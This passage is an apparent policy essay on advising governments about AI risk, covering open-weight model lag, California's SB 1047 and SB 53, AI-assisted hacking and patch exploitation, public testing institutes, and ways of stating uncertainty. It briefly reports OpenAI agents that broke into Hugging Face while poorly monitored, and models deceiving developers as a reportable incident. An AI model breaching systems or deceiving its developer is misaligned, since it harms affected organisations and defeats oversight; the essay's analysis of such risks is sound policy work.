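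Officials also know little about who uses the models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairs reported in November that such models were already widely used but that "much of that use is hard to track". The committees learned the details by asking companies for documents and briefings. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, were using the models for work such as customer assistance and coding, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

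Estimates of how much time there is to prepare before open-weight models catch up with closed ones depend on how people measure the gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model's score and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison for hacking ability alone, and Epoch AI has one for general ability. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

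| Measure | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|
| General index, best model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese), 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General index, best American model (Amazon Ergo), same day (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
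| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The larger gap on private tests may mean that open-weight developers train more heavily for the public ones. The measures also differ on past gaps. By one count the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, but Raschka puts R1 130 days behind and Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, only 71 days behind. If Raschka is right, the lead time was about ten weeks when NTIA gave its advice. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The figure of 93 days is higher only because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

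The House chairs say it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind, particularly in cybersecurity. They cite a September report in which an American developer said Zhipu's newest model could turn software flaws into complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. That five-month gap is close to Barry's six to seven months, and the developer presumably competes with Zhipu. The exact gap matters less than whether governments can act within it. No estimate in the table is longer than ten months, and few legislatures could pass a law in that time if they began only when a closed model showed the ability.

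NTIA was right not to recommend restrictions in 2024. The evidence was thin, and a US law would not have bound the Chinese companies that now publish the best open-weight models. The chairs blame much of China's apparent progress on developers who harvested answers from closed American models, and a ban on publishing weights would not have stopped them. But when there is so little time to respond, monitoring helps only if somebody has already prepared a response, and NTIA's recommendations don't say what to do if the government never builds the capacity. Congress has turned to other remedies. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

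Some people think the missing preparations did little damage. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued this autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Zhipu's model had reached roughly the same level, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little sign of disaster. By 30 October, after a run of serious software flaws had come to light, he was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it", and thought "fine" understated the expensive work ahead for anyone who had not expected it.

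### "The evidence is too thin": California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Critics included members of Congress who objected to its emphasis on "hypothetical risks". Their advice rested on the premises that the evidence of severe risk was weak and that waiting for more evidence would be safe.

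Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but said that a rule based on model size could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also asked for advice from a group of experts led in part by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill.

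Bommasani, Singer and their colleagues finished the group's report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, in June 2025. They recommended transparency, outside risk assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also noted that the evidence on weapons and on loss of control had grown even since their March draft. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
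|---|---|---|
| Size of model | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the heaviest duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish it and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No such duty |
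| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Both sides made claims in 2024 that events have since tested, at least partly.

| Claim in 2024 | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold based on size would miss smaller but equally dangerous models | Newsom | DeepSeek released R1 less than four months later, built on a model that took about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold to train |
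| Washington should make these rules, not California | OpenAI, among others | Congress had passed no such law by December 2026 |
| The bill would drive engineers and companies out of California | OpenAI | Nobody can tell, because the duties in dispute never took effect |
| Frontier models might soon help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure | More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies | Eight months later Anthropic could not rule out serious help with weapons, and models became much better at hacking in 2026 |

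Newsom was right about small models, yet he signed SB 53 with the same threshold. The argument for leaving the matter to Washington has weakened. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are skeptical of heavy regulation, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides support. The employees were right about what models would soon be able to do. But a dangerous ability doesn't always lead to disaster, and their letter said only that models "may" pose such risks.

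The critics' first premise was fair in August 2024, when tests of current models gave little reason to think they could help much with a weapon. The critics were wrong about the second premise, that the state could wait safely, mainly because they judged the whole bill by the evidence needed for its strictest parts. As in the invented example, testing duties need much weaker evidence than a licence does, and SB 1047 combined duties of both kinds. Thin evidence was a decent reason to reject the ban on risky releases but a poor reason to reject safety plans and whistleblower protection, which California later adopted. The bill's supporters deserve some of the blame because they put everything in one bill.

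The delay did harm, but nobody can say how much. California got its disclosure rules about a year later than it might have, and it still does not require audits. An auditor who visited OpenAI in early 2026 might have noticed that the company was not properly monitoring the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, or might have only checked paperwork and missed the problem. SB 53 may not have required a report on that breach. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophe, though it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

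Supporters of SB 1047 can fairly say that SB 53 is too weak, and Bommasani and Singer's group did recommend outside assessment. Newsom's defenders can reply that a widely supported law is better than a stricter one that its opponents would have spent years fighting. The veto did at least lead to a law. It would look much worse if Newsom had asked for more evidence without appointing anyone to collect it.

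### Does automated bug-finding favour defenders?

In "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that automated bug-finding tends to favour defenders. This was part of their case for spending on resilience rather than limiting who can use capable models.

The historical evidence was good. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Although anyone can download one, they became mainly a defensive tool. Defenders usually have better access to the systems they are testing, and once they fix a flaw, attackers can't use it against updated machines.

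Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, was the first severe test of the claim. In April 2026 it became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in December the two OpenAI models broke into a much better protected network in every completed run, although the institute had not deliberately left a way in.

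These results show how good the models are at attacking, but not whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, because the simulation had no defenders using it. Figures from real networks are more useful. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. According to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Exploitation still had not risen to match, but Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come.

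Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that cheap, capable open-weight models were part of the reason, though the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. This statement and the earlier one can both be true if criminals used AI for attacks they would have made anyway, or if reports of incidents took weeks to arrive. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that an attacker also breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

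The claim about defenders conflates finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix. AI has plainly helped with finding and fixing flaws, but installing a fix still depends on people, who have to test the update, find a quiet hour to restart the system and perhaps get a manager's approval. A published fix also tells attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that for six releases of the Firefox browser, Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Many new fixes may therefore increase the danger for a while for an organisation that updates slowly.

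So the claim has held up fairly well for large software makers and poorly for everyone who is late to install their updates. It was also too vague to be proved wrong, because it used "tends to favour" with no date and no indication of which defenders it covered. Kapoor and Narayanan were more specific in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence, as computer worms did for a time when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They still recommend strengthening those defences, which seems right, but the 2025 claim on its own gave a minister little reason to hurry.

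Defenders got ahead this spring partly because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. This is awkward for Kapoor and Narayanan, because a restriction on access helped make their claim about defenders come true. They can answer that Anthropic acted voluntarily and for a short time, and that they accept such delays may help, but defenders never needed that kind of head start with fuzzers.

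Experts still disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that it helps attackers more, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps towards doing harm. In the Firefox case, an attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious website.

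### Public testing institutes

The advice to build capacity was tested unusually quickly. In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute proposed a national laboratory, called Sentinel, to study and test frontier AI. The British government had already set aside £100 million for a taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November, when the United States also announced an institute. Supporters assumed that governments could not rely on companies' own tests alone, that a public body could hire people able to do better, and that companies would give them access.

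None of this was certain to work, and no law required companies to hand over a model. The hiring worked, since a department that started with one AI researcher had a sizeable technical team within about a year. Access has also worked reasonably well. In December the institute tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have done without the company's help.

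The NCSC, which had advised on the design of the harder networks, responded to the result at once with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A company's announcement that its own product was dangerously good at hacking would have been easier to dismiss as marketing.

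The test settled a fairly narrow question. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which at 95 percent confidence means a true success rate of at least 78 percent in that setup. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons not to extend the finding to real companies. No security team was watching, the public version has safeguards, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. To its credit, the institute disclosed the mistake, but another run without it would be needed to show how much the head start helped. The institute has not yet reported how other developers' newest models perform on this network, so the result can't be used to rank developers.

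Public tests become obsolete as quickly as other benchmarks. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected its hardest network to last "for a lot longer". A single grant to build a good test is therefore not enough. Testing also carries risks, as the institute's exercise with Claude Mythos 5 showed.

An institute can't decide what should follow from its findings. The British one is a research organisation inside a government department and has no power to stop a release. The American one, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, did not publicly resolve the June dispute over the severity of the flaw in Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

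A sceptic could say that METR and other private groups already test models, and that voluntary public testing lets companies reassure people by pointing to the tests. The second objection is more serious because the reassurance could be false, as in the fifth future of the invented example. That objection hardly applies to the December result, which alarmed people, but it would apply if the institute found nothing and a minister announced that the model was safe.

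The advice to found these institutes looks like the best of the four, partly because it was more modest. It didn't depend on a forecast of when dangerous abilities would arrive, and the institutes would have been fairly cheap to close if progress had stalled. They also give an early indication of what open-weight models will probably be able to do, which NTIA's monitoring lacked. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October GPT-6 Astra was tied for first on Epoch AI's general index. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on hacking, anyone may be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra by about May 2027. Hospitals and small agencies have roughly until then to install their updates.

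## Writing the recommendation

Some advice on AI, such as the pause letter and the claim that automated bug-finding favours defenders, was too vague to apply or test. More precise wording would have helped readers find its weak points sooner, though it would not have made the advice right.

### Two scales for stating uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments, and its many authors have to describe uncertainty in the same way. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives them two separate scales. Likelihood is the probability of an event, and each term on the scale stands for a range of probabilities. Confidence is a judgement of how well founded a finding is, from "very low" to "very high". It depends on whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust,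 and on how closely the evidence agrees.

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, but its likelihood terms have different meanings.

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
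|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An event with a 40 percent chance is "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist and "unlikely" to an intelligence analyst. Such terms can also be too imprecise for the decision. In the invented example, the legislature should require testing if the chance of fast progress is above 9 percent. ICD 203 defines "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 percent, so a minister who hears that fast progress is "very unlikely" in that sense can't tell whether to legislate.

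The two standards differ more on what to do when the evidence is poor. IPCC authors normally give a probability only when their confidence is high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report that without assigning a confidence level, and they must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. ODNI tells analysts to state a likelihood for their major judgements, and not to avoid difficult ones "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

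Most forecasts of AI progress have limited evidence and low agreement, so under the IPCC's rules an adviser would usually give no probability. That suits an assessment that makes no recommendations. ODNI's rule is better for someone advising a minister who has to vote, because any vote implies a view of the odds. The adviser can combine the two approaches by giving the range of estimates and then describing the evidence in the IPCC's terms.

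Confidence levels have caused trouble even for professionals. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), released five years later, points out that ICD 203 never defined them. Agencies used different criteria, and sentences that contained both a likelihood and a confidence level confused senior readers. ODNI now forbids that combination, but the paper found that the confusion continued. It gives the example of an analyst who says that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then expresses low confidence in that judgement, which leaves the reader with no idea what to do.

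The estimated chance of fast progress determines which policy option looks best today. Confidence in that estimate mostly affects how soon to review the recommendation, since an estimate based on little evidence may change a lot when new evidence arrives.

Two of the IPCC's working rules would also help advisers on AI. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge and become overconfident. They also suggest judging a condition separately from its consequence. For example, nobody knows whether a developer will publish the weights of a dangerous model next year, but if one does, almost certainly no law could recall them. If an adviser combines these two judgments into one uncertain sentence, readers won't learn that the second is well established.

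### How readers interpret the words

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested the IPCC's probability terms on 223 people at an American university. Each person read 13 sentences from a climate report, four of them slightly altered, and estimated the probability the authors intended. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the official table defining the terms, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

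A quarter of the participants took "very likely", which means above 90 percent, to mean less than 70 percent. When the text included numbers, 41 percent of the estimates were outside the official range, which is still poor, compared with 53 percent when it didn't. Some of the error came from the sentences themselves. Three of the six that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, as in a claim that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent.

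The general pattern held up, however, in a later survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages (Budescu, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, 2016). In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 percent than intended. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the public's average reading of "very unlikely" was 41 percent. Someone who misreads a report on AI in the same way will be far too alarmed by a "very unlikely" catastrophe and too relaxed about a "very likely" harm.

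*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people, mostly Australians. Participants read eight sentences from American intelligence reports and gave the lowest and highest probability the writer might have meant by each. The researchers measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range |
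|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% |
| Words with a link to the table | 39% |
| Words with the range in a pop-up | 40% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people who had a link ever clicked on it, so a glossary at the back of a briefing will do little, and putting a number in the sentence is much more effective.

Most of these readers were members of the public, and ministers may do better. In a questionnaire published in 1964, 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers were asked to put numbers on such phrases. The policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities, so an analyst who wrote "probably" was giving them a weaker warning than intended.

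### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Advisers sometimes leave out the numbers because they fear a range will make them look ignorant. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. The 5,780 participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were.

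People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers fell only slightly, and mostly when the text said in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. A numerical range had little effect on trust. Readers did not register vague hedges such as "about" or "estimated" as uncertainty, so these hedges did not work as warnings.

Those figures described the present or the past, whereas AI policy depends on forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reviews mixed results, including a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. An adviser on AI should probably expect to lose some trust by giving a range. But participants in these experiments gave their opinions soon after reading the figures, so none of the experiments measured trust a year later,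 when a confident single number has turned out to be wrong. Leicht's account of the advocates who lost credibility over biological weapons suggests that this later loss can be larger than the loss from giving a range.

### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised what he calls "incredible certitude", the habit of giving policymakers exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. In March 2010, for example, the US Congressional Budget Office told Congress that a health care bill would cut the deficit by $138 billion over ten years. The estimate depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would react to an unprecedented law, but the office gave no range. Manski does not blame the office's staff, because Congress expects a single number and everybody has agreed to treat it as certain.

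He also describes "dueling certitudes", where two experts make firm but conflicting predictions from different assumptions. In the 1990s, a RAND study concluded that treating heavy cocaine users was a much cheaper way to reduce drug use than attacking production abroad. A study from the Institute for Defense Analyses argued strongly for attacking the supply. A National Research Council committee reviewed both and found neither reliable enough to guide policy. Politicians who had read only one of the studies would not have known about the dispute.

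Manski argues that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. He recommends starting with what follows from weak assumptions, then showing how each further assumption makes the answer more precise. The invented example can be presented this way.

| Assumption about the tests (invented figures) | Testing is the best option if the chance of fast progress is between |
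|---|---|
| None | 14% and 56% |
| Equally likely to be sound or poor | 9% and 62.5% |
| Certainly sound | 7% and 71% |

An adviser who assumes the tests are sound can recommend testing to more people, but fewer of those people should accept that assumption. Someone who puts the chance of fast progress at 12 percent needs to know that the recommendation depends on fast progress, but someone who puts it at 30 percent does not.

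Refusing to make any assumptions has a drawback too, since the resulting range may be too wide to rule anything out. That would have happened here if the loss figures had also been left open. Even then, Manski's method shows which assumption a minister has to accept to get an answer.

### Advocates and honest brokers

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence forbids intelligence analysts to let a preferred policy influence their judgements. A policy adviser has to recommend something, so that rule can apply only to the factual part of the advice.

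The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. offers a more useful distinction in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. An issue advocate argues for one option and tries to narrow the choice. An honest broker widens the choice, or at least clarifies it, by explaining what each option would do. If a visitor asks where to eat, an advocate names a restaurant, while a broker provides a guide to every restaurant in town. (Pielke has two further roles for experts who stay out of the choice altogether. One of them, the science arbiter, answers factual questions on request, which is fairly close to what the International AI Safety Report does.)

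Pielke considers both advocacy and brokering legitimate. He mainly criticises stealth advocacy, in which experts present the policy they prefer as if the science required it. "The evidence shows that we need licences" is an example, because that conclusion also depends on a judgement about how much delay is acceptable.

Critics object that nobody can be a neutral broker. Someone has to decide which options to list, and in the invented example that decision can determine the result. Adding a pause on frontier training to the table changed the option with the smallest maximum regret from testing to the licence. A broker who left out the pause as unrealistic would have influenced the vote without recommending anything. The objection is correct, and Pielke partly accepts it, since he thinks a group with varied views can act as a broker more easily than one person.

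Brokering can still be distinct from advocacy. An adviser can recommend testing and also explain which beliefs would make a licence or no rule the better choice. A minister who holds those beliefs can then use the same advice to reach a different decision, which stealth advocacy is meant to prevent.

Disclosure can repair some of the remaining damage. Sarma and colleagues describe in general terms what type of funders they have, link to a full list, and state that donors have no influence over the findings. They also name the three language models that drafted most of their text. These disclosures help readers who want to know, for instance, whether an AI company paid for the work or whether a company's product wrote it.

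A statement of interests doesn't tell the reader how much to discount the advice, however, and it can make the advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Among advisers who earned more if the guess was high, those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the guessers didn't discount their advice enough. Advisers may feel that exaggerating is fair once they have warned people.

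An adviser's past positions deserve disclosure as much as financial interests do, because someone who has publicly predicted that AI would arrive slowly, or quickly, has a reputation to protect. ODNI requires analysts to say how a major judgement differs from earlier ones and what new information or reasoning led to the change. An adviser on AI could do this in two sentences: "Last year I advised against any rule. I have changed my mind because of the Hugging Face breach."

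Disclosure can't reveal an option that nobody in the room thought of. The best remedy is probably to invite someone who disagrees and let them write the paragraph on dissent.

### A specimen recommendation

The following advice is for the legislature in the invented example, and its figures are also invented. "Fast progress" means dangerous capabilities arrive fast.

> We recommend requiring developers to test frontier models and disclose the results, but not requiring a licence yet. Testing is the best of the three options if the chance of fast progress is between 9 and 62.5 percent. Below that range, it would be better to pass no rule, and above it, to require a licence. Your advisers' estimates run from 15 to 50 percent, with a median of 30, but the evidence is limited and agreement is low. The 9 to 62.5 percent range assumes that the tests are as likely to be sound as poor, and that you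 accept how the attached table weighs delay against harm. The cost of testing could change this advice. At four times the assumed cost, testing is best only between 29 and 40 percent. Officials can ask developers for their costs before the vote. The strongest objection is that a dangerous model may pass its tests and hospitals may then trust it. If that is as likely as sound tests or poor ones, the range narrows to between 17 and 54 percent, and the adviser who says 15 percent would pass no rule. We recommend reviewing the rule on 1 December 2027, after the first yearly trial, and requiring a licence if at least 30 of the 100 volunteers with a model finish the laboratory tasks and no more than 10 of the 100 without one do. We recommend repealing the rule if two trials in a row fall short and outsiders confirm that the testers tried hard.

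The recommendation depends more on the cost of testing than on the speed of progress, although the advisers disagree more about the speed. All their estimates fall within the range from 9 to 62.5 percent, so they can recommend the same bill. If testing turned out to cost four times as much, the adviser who says 15 percent would want no rule and the one who says 50 percent would want a licence.

One weakness of the specimen is that its triggers suit fewer people than its recommendation does. A successful trial is six times as likely in a fast future as in a slow one, which is enough to justify a licence only for someone who initially puts the chance of a fast future at about 22 percent or more. Two failures justify repeal only for someone who starts at about 34 percent or less. The adviser whose estimate is 15 percent should want a second success before requiring a licence, and the one whose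 estimate is 50 percent should want a third failure before repealing the rule. A longer version would include a note that the triggers are based on the middle estimate of 30 percent.

Before developers deploy AI in critical areas such as health care, Salaudeen and colleagues want them to state which claims each test is supposed to support. The disclosure rule could require the same statement with every published result, which would make hospitals less likely to mistake a pass on one test for proof of safety.

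An overconfident adviser might have written this instead:

> Dangerous AI is coming fast, and testing will keep the public safe. Pass the testing rule now.

This contradicts itself. A minister who was sure that dangerous capabilities were coming fast should require a licence, because certainty is well above the 62.5 percent threshold. Promising safety would also encourage the misplaced trust that makes testing dangerous. And if progress proved slow, the minister would have good reason to ignore the adviser's next warning.

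An evasive adviser might have written this:

> Experts disagree about the pace of AI, and acting too early or too late carries risks. The government should monitor developments closely and keep a proportionate response under review.

Nobody could prove the evasive memo wrong, and supporters of all three options could quote it. In practice, a minister who followed it would pass nothing. On the table's figures, passing nothing is the best choice only if the chance of fast progress is below 9 percent, and every adviser puts it higher, so the memo leads to a policy that none of them supports.

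### Will busy officials read it?

One objection is that ministers have no time for conditions and will read at most the first line. Manski tells a story about an economist who gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range. Johnson reportedly replied that ranges were for cattle and asked for a number.

*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes American intelligence agencies' tests of how much officials want to know about uncertainty. In 1974 and 1975, senior defense officials, including Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, made some of the strongest complaints about vague language. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began adding percentages to its judgements, along with a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the sources. It later asked 750 readers of one product what they thought. Of the 128 who replied, most liked the percentages, but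 few cared for the letters.

The people who replied may have been the ones who liked numbers. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found little demand for explicit probabilities. The practice faded within a few years, and Marchio thinks an important reason was that Ellsworth and other officials who pushed for it had left. Some officials clearly want to know how sure their advisers are, but an adviser can't count on the next official wanting to know.

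Sarma and colleagues add that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. A minister who learns that there is a 30 percent chance of fast progress still doesn't know what to do. On this account, the remedy is more conditional advice, as long as the conditions concern the minister's own options. For example, a busy minister can use the advice "Pass this bill unless you think the chance of fast progress is below 9 percent."

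The objection is right that a memo should be short. Readers are justified in skipping one with eleven caveats, and the writer can cut most caveats because they wouldn't change the recommendation, whichever way they turned out. ODNI asks for the main message first, and a minister who reads only the specimen's first two sentences still knows what to do. The rest is for the minister's staff and for opponents who will look for the weak point.

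The most important conditions should go into the bill as well as the memo. If the law contains the review date and the triggers, the head of the testing institute must certify the result of each trial even if the minister who read the advice has changed jobs.
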